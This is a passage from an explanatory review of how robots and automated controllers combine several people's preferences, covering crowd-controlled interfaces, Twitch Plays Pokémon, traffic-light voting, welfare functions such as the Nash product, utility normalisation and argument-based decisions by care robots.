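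The bonus encourages people to vote for what they expect to win. Suppose each vote uses one point and backing the winner earns three. Carla would like the Actor to open a window, but she gives the window a 20 per cent chance of winning and the stairs 60 per cent. If her own vote is unlikely to change the result, she can expect to gain 0.8 points by voting for the stairs and lose 0.4 by voting for the window. If she keeps voting honestly, she may run out of points and have to sit out later votes. The bonus therefore puts people with unpopular views at a disadvantage when they vote honestly, whereas operating the workshop robot discourages dishonesty.

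Donath and colleagues recognise that the right rewards depend on how the interface is used. In a remote lecture, for example, they would want to encourage every question, even those nobody else backs. They had mostly tried the interface with a person playing the computer game Riven and had not yet evaluated it, so their work provides no evidence of how strongly the bonus affected people's votes.

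### Several workers at one keyboard

*Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) describes Legion, a system that let a group of strangers operate somebody else's computer. The computer's user marked out part of the screen, wrote a short description of the task and offered a price. Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, watched live video of that area and sent back key presses and mouse clicks, which Legion had to merge into the input of a single operator.

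The researchers compared five ways of doing this, which they call mediators. In the main test, workers used the keyboard to drive a small robot around obstacles to a tea kettle a few feet away. The researchers tested each mediator ten times, for up to ten minutes each time.

| Mediator | Whose input counts | Successful attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One worker's | 4 | 56 seconds |
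| Mob | Everyone's, in order of arrival | 8 | 206 seconds |
| Vote | The most popular input in each second | 8 | 232 seconds |
| Active | A random worker's, until that worker stops | 10 | 166 seconds |
| Leader | That of the worker who has agreed most with the crowd | 10 | 102 seconds |

Three local students, who drove the robot alone, took 46 seconds on average. Solo control was nearly as fast when it worked, but a worker who didn't finish quickly tended to disconnect, leaving nobody driving. Under mob or vote control, some workers might steer left around an obstacle while others steered right. If the balance shifted from second to second, the robot followed neither route, whereas a single driver could carry out a whole plan.

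Ten attempts are too few to show that eight successes are worse than ten. The leader's advantage over a randomly chosen driver was statistically significant, though the times varied widely. A second test gave clearer evidence against voting. Workers had to copy a handwritten table into a spreadsheet, and could fill in the cells in any order. Voting failed all ten times, while the leader and active mediators each succeeded nine times. With so many keys and cells available, workers seldom chose the same input in the same second.

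To choose a leader, Legion gives each worker i a weight vᵢ and updates it after every second:

new vᵢ = ρvᵢ + (1 − ρ)·(aᵢ·c) / (|aᵢ||c|)

Here aᵢ lists the share of worker i's inputs that went to each key, c lists the same shares for the whole crowd, and ρ, a number below 1, sets how slowly the past loses influence. The fraction is 1 if the worker's mix of inputs matches the crowd's and 0 if the worker and the crowd have no keys in common.

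Suppose 70 per cent of the crowd's inputs are "up", 10 per cent "left" and 20 per cent "right". A worker who presses only "up" has an agreement score of 0.95, and one who presses only "left" has 0.14. If ρ is 0.9 and both start with a weight of 0.5, their new weights are about 0.55 and 0.46. If the inputs stay the same for many seconds, the weights approach the agreement scores.

Legion gives more weight to workers who act like everyone else, whereas Critch's robot gave more weight to people who predicted its observations well. Legion's rule makes sense when all the workers want the robot to reach the same kettle, since the crowd is then a reasonable guide to how to drive it. Lasecki and colleagues point out that a worker who keeps pressing "left" may have misunderstood the task, may be malicious, or may be trying another way to complete it.

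A fourth possibility is that the worker wants to go somewhere else. Suppose three workers want to reach the kettle and two equally skilled workers want to reach a cup on the other side of the room. The three will agree more with the crowd, so one of them will usually lead, and the robot may never visit the cup. Everyone in the experiments had the same goal, so the results can't show how well the leader rule would handle such a group.

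Each worker's pay also depended on the rest of the crowd. Workers earned 5 cents if the crowd completed the task and up to 10 cents more, depending on how much they agreed with the crowd and how long the task took. When an early version of the interface showed which key the crowd had chosen, workers quickly learned to copy it to raise their agreement score. The quality of the input fell, so the researchers stopped showing the chosen key. Although the workers agreed on where the robot should go, copying meant that their key presses no longer showed how they thought it should get there.

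Hiding the crowd's choice created another problem. Several workers emailed the researchers to complain that the computer was not responding even though they were following the instructions. Lasecki and colleagues suspect that workers who felt ignored left earlier. In a group with real disagreements, this could unintentionally silence a minority, because the people whose wishes lose most often would be the most likely to leave. The system would then detect less disagreement than there was.

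Legion could also share control between its crowd and the user who had hired it. In one trial, a user typed on an on-screen keyboard while workers picked from its suggested words, but they often picked too early and disrupted the typing. Another mode settled disagreements by giving the user so much weight that she always led, and the crowd took over only when she left. Since workers earned more by agreeing with the leader, they had a reason to learn her way of doing the task. The researchers suggest using this mode to train a crowd by demonstration.

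### A million players and one character

In February 2014, an anonymous developer started Twitch Plays Pokémon, a stream of the game Pokémon Red on the video platform Twitch. A program passed commands from the chat window to the game. Anybody could type one of seven commands to move the character, accept or cancel a choice, or open the menu. Over 17 days, more than a million people did so without pay. *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2019) analyses the log of what they typed.

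At first the program sent every command to the game in order of arrival, like Legion's mob mediator. The game ignored any command that arrived while the character was still carrying out another, so chance partly determined which ones took effect. The video also reached players 20 to 30 seconds late, so they had to choose commands for a character that had already moved.

On the third day, the character reached a path beside a ledge. One player alone could have crossed the area in under two minutes, but the crowd took more than 15 hours. One step down at the wrong moment dropped the character off the ledge, and the players had to walk back to the start of the path.

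Some people pressed "down" on purpose to annoy the others. Among the most active players, the study finds that 7 per cent used "down" unusually often, and 1 per cent used it for more than half of their commands. A penalty for dishonest turns would not deter such players, because they enjoy the disruption.

The study also simulates the ledge with 100 players who see the character 25 seconds late. If they all send the best command for the position they see, the character never gets across. By the time they see it reach a turning, it has already walked past, and they correct the mistake just as late. A few random commands break this loop. The crossing takes almost 3,000 hours on average when 1 per cent of players act at random, and is fastest when about 40 per cent do. Even a few saboteurs can help if there is little other randomness.

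The study concludes that people who deviated from the crowd made it possible to finish the area, but this benefit comes from the delay. If the simulated players saw the character's true position and always sent the best command, the character would walk straight out. The model also assumes that well-meaning players never allow for the delay, although some real players knew about it and tried to correct for it.

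### A vote on how to share control

By the sixth day, the players had been stuck on a puzzle for almost 24 hours, and the developer changed the rules. The program now counted commands over ten-second periods, later reduced to five, and carried out only the most popular one. Many players objected and began sending "start9", which opened and closed the menu repeatedly and left the character unable to move. Within three minutes these messages rose from four a minute to more than 300, and the game stalled for over eight minutes. The developer restored the old rules.

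About two hours later, he let the players choose between the two systems by typing "democracy" for the vote or "anarchy" for the original method. The game switched to democracy when democracy's share of these choices passed 75 per cent, and switched back when it fell below 25 per cent. He later changed these limits to 80 and 50 per cent.

Nearly 400,000 people took part in this contest. Of these, 54 per cent voted only for democracy, 28 per cent only for anarchy, and 18 per cent at least once for each. Yet the players spent most of the remaining game under anarchy, partly because the threshold for switching modes was high. Among people who always voted the same way, about two thirds chose democracy, which was not enough to switch.

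The supporters of democracy also found it hard to keep control once they had won. Each time the mode changed to democracy, they stopped voting and went back to playing, while supporters of anarchy kept voting and soon changed it back. On the ninth day, the character reached an area that allowed only a limited number of steps, where random commands were especially harmful. There, supporters of democracy learned to keep voting, and democracy lasted longer. Because they could not play while voting, the outcome depended on who was willing to give up playing as well as on how many people preferred each system.

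The study suggests that people who preferred anarchy enjoyed seeing the game respond immediately, even to somebody else's command, while those who preferred democracy wanted more control over where the game went. Players were not asked for their reasons, so this is a plausible guess. Visitors to the sweet-fetching robot in *RoboCrowd* similarly spent longer on tasks that were more fun to control. A system that picks the rule that makes the fastest progress may therefore give users less of what they came for.

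### What the commands reveal about preferences

A robot that used a noisy-choice model to learn the players' wishes from this log would make several mistakes. On the ledge, players typed "left" more often whenever they typed "right" less often. The exit was on the right, but after every fall the players had to go left to start the path again, so someone who typed "left" usually wanted to end up on the right.

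The robot would therefore have to match each command to the position the sender had seen 20 to 30 seconds earlier. The log for this part of the game records times only to the minute, so the match would be very rough. For the same reason, the study could not determine whether players who seemed to act at random were confused or were deliberately trying to break the loop. A "down" command could be sabotage, a mistake, a late reaction or an attempt to help.

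Combining everyone's commands did little harm on the ledge. People who sent only one or two commands, nearly half of all players there, sent much the same mix at any given time as the most active players. In the choice between anarchy and democracy, however, less active players were more likely to support democracy, so counting messages instead of people would have underestimated its support.

Votes for democracy did not all mean the same thing either. On the two days the study examines most closely, fewer than 5 per cent of voters moved from anarchy to democracy at any time. Switching the other way came in bursts when the crowd left democracy mode. The study takes this to mean that some people supported democracy only to get past an obstacle and then lost interest. On that reading, their votes reflected an immediate need rather than a preference for how to play.

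The players also watched and copied one another. Supporters of anarchy sent "start9" in protest whenever democracy won. They were still doing so ten days after the first protest, although fewer than 10 per cent of the protesters by then had taken part in the first one. Newcomers had learned the custom from earlier players. Under anarchy, the same command would have disrupted the game the protesters wanted to play. A model that treated each message as independent evidence of one person's tastes would count a single custom thousands of times.

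## Traffic lights and household robots that weigh several people's interests

Twitch Plays Pokémon turned its players' messages directly into moves. A system can instead let people vote on its goals, and then choose the actions itself. In *Dynamic Value Alignment through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) simulated a traffic light that works this way. Their study builds directly on the work of Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues.

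Two one-way roads cross at the simulated junction, and only one can have a green light at a time. When the researchers trained a controller only to minimise the number of stops, it learned never to change the lights. Cars on one road never stopped, while cars on the other stopped once and then waited indefinitely. The researchers expected votes to help in such cases, because drivers stuck at the red light would start to care more about waiting than about stops.

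### How drivers' votes reach the light

The method has four steps:

1. Before the light goes into use, the designers train a separate neural network for each objective. One estimates future stops and the other future waiting time, both for switching the light and for leaving it alone.
2. Every five seconds, the controller polls the drivers who are approaching the junction. Each driver votes for the objective that the light should pursue for everyone.
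3. The votes become weights. Under majority voting, the winning objective gets all the weight. Under proportional voting, each objective's weight is its share of the votes.
4. The controller rescales each network's estimates to lie between 0 and 1, averages them using the weights, and takes the action with the higher average.

If Q_k(a) is the estimated value of action a under objective k, its rescaled value is

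q_k(a) = exp(Q_k(a)) / Σ_b exp(Q_k(b))

where b runs over the possible actions. This is the formula of the noisy-choice model, used here to express how much better one action is than the other.

Suppose the controller expects 10 stops and 40 minutes of waiting if it leaves the light alone, and 12 stops and 39.5 minutes of waiting if it switches. The rescaled value of leaving the light alone is 0.88 for stops and 0.38 for waiting. Under proportional voting, the controller switches the light only if more than about 76 per cent of drivers vote for shorter waits, whereas just over half would be enough under majority voting. Proportional voting therefore lets a minority block an action that is much worse for its own objective and only slightly better for the majority's.

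Korecki and colleagues rescale the estimates to make the two objectives comparable, but the result still depends on the units. If the designers measured waiting in seconds, the half-minute difference would count as 30 rather than 0.5. The rescaled value of leaving the light alone would then be almost zero on the waiting objective, and the light would switch with only about 43 per cent of the vote.

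The researchers tested six levels of traffic, from 17 to 64 cars, and simulated 100 separate hours at each. Half the drivers preferred fewer stops and half preferred shorter waits. A controller trained only on waiting time switched constantly, which kept waits close to zero but caused many stops. Both voting methods did well on both measures, though neither matched the specialised controllers on the measure each was trained on. Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four levels of traffic and equally well at a fifth. In the heaviest traffic, it produced fewer stops but longer waits.

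Designers could also skip voting and train one controller on a fixed combination of the two objectives. When Korecki and colleagues added the objectives with equal weights, the controller again caused hardly any stops but very long waits. Multiplying them worked better, and in light traffic it beat proportional voting on both measures. Voting had the advantage in heavy traffic, where each fixed combination did badly on one of the measures.

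The simulation kept each driver's preference fixed, even at a red light, so it doesn't test the researchers' original idea that voting could free drivers from a badly chosen objective. The light avoided the deadlock because half the drivers wanted shorter waits from the start.

Korecki and colleagues assume that drivers trust the voting rule, much as they trust today's traffic lights, and that drivers vote honestly. They base the second assumption on the exception to Gibbard's theorem for choices between two options. That argument works for a single vote among drivers who care only about which objective wins. But a driver at a red light probably cares more about getting a green one. If switching the lights would shorten waits, she should vote for shorter waits even if she thinks fewer stops would be better for the city. The vote is also repeated 720 times an hour, which can produce far more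 than two sequences of lights.

### Which comparisons each welfare function needs

The designers of the traffic light had to decide how many stops are as bad as a minute of waiting. Designers of a system that adds up people's utilities must similarly decide how to weigh Ana's gains against Ben's. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) and *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use results from social choice theory to help engineers make this decision. Their approach is *welfarist*, meaning it judges outcomes only by how good or bad they are for each person.

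Both papers start from axioms that a ranking of outcomes should satisfy. The Pareto principle requires the group to rank one outcome above another if everyone is better off with the first. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on how people value those two. Hall and colleagues add continuity, so that tiny errors in people's values cannot overturn a clear ranking. With at least three outcomes, these axioms imply that the group's ranking comes from some social welfare function W.

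Even the Pareto principle rules out some popular measures of fairness. Suppose one outcome gives two people losses of 1 and 2, and another gives them losses of 3 each. Hall and colleagues point out that a designer who minimised the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, would choose the second, although it is worse for both people.

The axioms allow more than one function W, and the choice among them depends on which comparisons between people the designer can justify. For example, if nobody knows whether Ana and Ben use the same scale, changing Ben's scale should not change what the robot does.

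| What the designer can compare | Changes that must not affect the choice | Welfare function |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | The same increasing transformation of everyone's utilities | Minimum |
| Each person's own gains, but nothing between people | A new scale and zero point for each person separately | Nash product |
| The size of different people's gains | A new common scale, and a new zero point for each person | Sum, with or without weights |
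| Both gains and levels of welfare | A new common scale and a common zero point | Average, with an adjustment for inequality |

Maximising the utility of the worst-off person needs one more assumption. If the designer knows only who is worse off than whom, and treats everyone alike, the axioms also allow a robot to maximise the utility of the best-off person or the person in the middle. Hall and colleagues exclude these alternatives by requiring that a transfer from someone better off to someone worse off never counts as harmful, provided that it doesn't reverse their positions or affect anyone else.

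When the designer can't compare people at all, the axioms leave only dictatorships. Both papers escape this result by relaxing independence, so that the ranking may also depend on one fixed benchmark, such as what people would get without the system. This leads to the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it for bargaining problems in 1950:

W(a) = Πᵢ (Rᵢ(a) − Rᵢ(a₀))^cᵢ

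Here a₀ is the benchmark, and cᵢ reflects how much person i is entitled to. If everyone has an equal claim, all the cᵢ are equal.

In the workshop's original choice, with a benchmark of zero, the Nash product is 90 × 27 = 2,430 for paperclips, 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the mixed batch and 0 × 63 = 0 for staples, so the robot makes the mixed batch. If Ben multiplied all his values by ten, every product would grow tenfold and the choice would stay the same. With the same change, a robot that maximised the sum would switch from paperclips to staples, Ben's preferred option. A robot that maximised the minimum would switch from the mixed batch to paperclips, because Ben would already seem to be doing well.

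The Nash product is sensitive to the benchmark instead. If Ana could get 20 without the robot, her gains would fall to 70 for the paperclips and 30 for the mixed batch. The products would then be 1,890 and 1,500, so the robot would make paperclips. This rule gives more to people with a good alternative, so they have a reason to overstate how good that alternative is.

Shilov and colleagues apply the Nash product to irrigation, where farmers grow different crops and a regulator can't easily tell how much each would gain from more water. Suppose farmer i owns water rights cᵢ and gains qᵢ from each unit of water xᵢ. If getting no water is the benchmark, the logarithm of the Nash product is

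Σᵢ cᵢ log qᵢ + Σᵢ cᵢ log xᵢ

The first sum is the same however the regulator divides the water, so only the second matters. It is highest when each farmer's share of the water equals their share of the rights, a rule many places already use. The rule doesn't depend on anybody's qᵢ, so the regulator doesn't need to know these values, but also can't use the rule to give more water to a farmer who would gain far more from it.

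A traffic example shows the difference between comparing gains and comparing levels. Long-distance commuters have already spent time on one road when they join short-distance commuters on a second road into the city, which has a fast lane and a slow lane. If the designer compares only gains, a minute saved counts the same for everyone, so it doesn't matter who gets the fast lane. If the designer also compares total delays, the long-distance commuters have a claim to it.

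### What unit-sum normalisation changes

Designers often have people's utilities but no common scale for them. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and unit-sum normalisation is one way to fill the gap. Research on distortion usually adopts it by convention, as Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues do. Whether designers normalise can decide which option wins:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
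|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Ana's utility, normalised | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Ben's utility, normalised | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Normalised sum | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The raw sum selects option 1 and the normalised sum selects option 2. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects reasons to prefer the normalised sum. Normalising gives everyone an equal say, as if each person had one vote to divide among the options. It also prevents people from gaining influence by scaling up their values. Without it, Ben could claim values of 0, 10 and 20, and option 3 would win with a sum of 20. With it, these claims become 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the same as before.

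Ben can still gain by misreporting how much he values the options relative to each other. If he claims not to care about option 2, his normalised values become 0, 0 and 1, and option 3 wins. His true utility rises from 1 to 2, while Ana's falls from 8 to 0. Normalisation therefore limits each person's influence, but it doesn't give them a reason to report their preferences honestly.

The main argument against normalising is that it hides how much each person has at stake. Suppose the utilities are minutes of work saved. If the robot chooses option 2 instead of option 1, Ana loses two minutes and Ben gains one. If Ben's values were only 0, 0.01 and 0.02, normalisation would turn them into the same numbers as before. The robot would still choose option 2, and Ana would lose two minutes so that Ben could save 0.6 seconds. Unit-sum normalisation still compares people, because it assumes that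 everyone's utilities have the same total. When a common unit such as time is available and people can't easily misstate it, the raw sum seems better.

Normalisation also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the designers add a fourth option that differs from option 1 only in colour and is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben. Ana's values now add up to 28, so the normalised value of option 2 to her falls from 0.44 to 0.29. Option 3 now wins by 0.67 to 0.62, although it is worth nothing to her. Adding another option that Ana likes has reduced her influence over the choice between options 2 and 3.

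Rescaling each person's values to run from 0 to 1 solves this problem, because a copy of an option doesn't change anybody's best or worst value. Economists call the resulting rule *relative utilitarianism*. In the example it also selects option 2, with or without the copy. But it can still violate independence, as Hall and colleagues show with three options that cost two people (2, 4), (4, 2) and (3, 3). The first two options tie. If the third option's costs change to (1, 8), the first option beats the second, although neither person's costs for those two options have changed.

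Relative utilitarianism nevertheless has several axiomatic defences, which *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) reviews. One, by Dhillon and Mertens, assumes that the list of options includes everyone's best and worst possibilities. A designer could fix such a list in advance, so that the options available on a particular day don't change anyone's scale. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, weakens the independence axiom instead. His axioms lead to a rule that averages people's beliefs and adds their rescaled utilities, so it also covers people who disagree about facts.

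Some results about normalised utilities remain true on any scale. Aziz proves that if an outcome achieves at least a fraction α of the highest normalised total, no alternative can give everybody at least 1/α times as much and somebody more. The half-harmonic, half-random rule for three products had a distortion of 2.28, so no alternative could give both Ana and Ben more than 2.28 times what they expect from that rule, whatever their true scales are. This guarantee is weak, because an outcome that gives Ana the most she could get and Ben nothing would also satisfy it.

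Distortion requires a fixed zero point as well as a scale. Shilov and colleagues show that if each person's zero point is arbitrary, designers can meaningfully say that one improvement in total welfare is three times as large as another, but not that one outcome has 20 per cent more welfare than another. In the example where Ana and Ben both ranked pins second, adding 1 to each of their values for every product would leave their preferences unchanged but reduce the ratio of the best total to the achieved total from 1.21 to 1.05.

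### Fair decisions can add up to an unfair result

Each decision a controller makes affects the situations it faces later, so a rule that makes each decision fair by itself can leave everybody worse off. Hall and colleagues therefore argue that designers should judge the whole closed loop, which includes the controller, the system it controls and the measurements it responds to.

In one of their examples, a controller must assign an unpleasant task twice. If one person does the task alone, it costs that person 10 and the other nothing. If two people split it, it costs each of them 8. The aim is to keep the worst-off person's cost as low as possible, but the best plan depends on when the designer applies this rule:

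| Plan | Worst cost each time, added up | Worst expected total | Average of the worst actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 20 | 10 | 15 |

A controller that considers each occasion separately will split the task both times, giving each person a total burden of 16. If they took turns, each would bear only 10. Comparing expected totals can also mislead, because it rates tossing a coin each time as highly as taking turns, even though the coin gives the same person the task twice half the time. To avoid this, the controller has to keep a record of what each person has already borne. The traffic light counts the votes afresh every five seconds and keeps no record of how long anyone has waited.

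Hall and colleagues also simulated a bus operator dividing four spare buses between a city and a suburb over a week. Demand in the city varied from day to day, and buses sometimes needed repairs. The aim was to help whichever area gained less. A controller that pursued this aim separately each day left both areas with smaller total gains than the other controllers did. Controllers that planned for average demand treated the areas almost equally in a typical week, but very unequally when demand in the city stayed high all week. The controller that kept track of past gains greatly reduced the inequality in both cases.

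Planning ahead can fail too if the controller keeps revising its plans. In *model predictive control*, a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then makes a new plan. Hall and colleagues simulated households that share a limited electricity grid. Under the minimum rule, one plan gave a household no grid energy at first and made up for it later. But if the controller makes a similar plan at every step, the household may never be compensated.

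The same simulation also tested a drop in the capacity of one power line. In theory, both the Nash product and the minimum rule spread the extra cost across all households, while the sum left nearly all of it with the households behind that line. In actual operation, the minimum rule placed an even larger burden than the sum did on the household with the greatest demand behind the line, although designers might choose that rule to protect it. Total cost was 4 per cent higher under the Nash product than under the sum, and 13 per cent higher under the minimum rule. Hall and colleagues say that guarantees for controllers that balance people's costs over time remain an open problem.

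All these controllers need to know people's utilities or a proxy for them. Hall and colleagues suggest using measured quantities, such as the solar power that a household exports, because people can't misreport them. A household could still change how much power it uses to influence the measurement, but it would usually have to give something up, as would someone who took a misleading turn at the controls of the workshop robot.

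### Weighing reasons instead of utilities

A robot in someone's home or in a clinic may have no such measurements. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it ask people for their reasons instead. In the paper's example, a robot in a healthcare facility tests older patients for frailty. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it and the patient may not, or the other way round.

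The robot represents each reason as an *argument*, which can support or attack other arguments. "Repeat the test" and "do not repeat it" are arguments too. Each argument starts with a base score b between 0 and 1. The robot then calculates d, the total strength of the argument's supporters minus that of its attackers, and adjusts the score:

- If d is positive, the strength is b + (1 − b)·d²/(1 + d²).
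- Otherwise, the strength is b − b·d²/(1 + d²).

When people disagree, the robot chooses the option with the greater strength. If the options tie, it can ask for more arguments or use another rule the designers have chosen.

Suppose the caregiver gives two reasons to repeat the tests if something goes wrong: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The patient replies that she is short of time. All base scores are 0.5. For repeating, d is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot would repeat a failed test. The patient then loses her balance, which supports the argument that she might fall and raises its strength to 0.6. This lowers d for repeating to −0.1. The strengths become 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot decides not to repeat the tests.

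This procedure has practical advantages over a learned utility function. The robot can take new observations into account immediately, without retraining, and its designers can trace a decision back to particular reasons. Those reasons could also help the robot explain its decisions, although Civit and colleagues haven't built that part yet. The procedure also lets people say what they reject as well as what they want.

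The procedure still adds up numbers for different people. In this example, every reason that supports one option attacks the other equally, so the side whose reasons have the greater total strength wins. Giving every argument a base score of 0.5 treats all reasons as equally important, much as unit-sum normalisation treats all people's stakes as equal. It also gives more influence to someone who can think of more reasons, and the caregiver would not have won at first with only one reason.

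Civit and colleagues developed the arguments with healthcare professionals and patients, but they evaluated the procedure by computation, not by letting people use it. They calculated the robot's decision for every possible combination of arguments, again with base scores of 0.5:

| Who wants to repeat the test | Arguments about falling | Combinations | Repeat | Do not repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
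| Patient | Included | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Patient | Removed | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Caregiver | Included | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| Caregiver | Removed | 8,192 | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The robot's apparent caution is partly a result of how the researchers counted. Any one of four observations is enough to signal a risk of falling, so the risk is present in 15 out of every 16 combinations. Real patients would probably show it much less often. The percentages therefore reflect the structure of the arguments and don't measure how often a robot would repeat tests in a clinic.

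Another calculation showed that arguments linked directly to one of the two options matter far more than arguments about other arguments. When the caregiver wanted to repeat a test and every argument was active, each of the caregiver's direct reasons added about 0.11 or 0.12 to the strength of the option to repeat it. The argument that somebody was available to watch for falls added about 0.01, because it only weakened the argument about the risk. Someone who wants to win would therefore gain more by adding new reasons than by answering the other side's, even when the answer ought to settle the matter.

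Designers could give important arguments higher base scores. Civit and colleagues suggest that a caregiver's arguments about health might deserve more weight than a patient's, but warn that this could reduce the patient's autonomy. They also consider letting users decide how important their own arguments are. In one example, a caregiver gives being short of time a score of 0.9, which outweighs the 0.7 given to the patient's wish for an accurate result. When other patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the score to 0.6 and the robot agrees to repeat the tests. A less honest caregiver could have kept the score at 0.9 in order to leave early. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard to detect such manipulation, but they haven't developed one.
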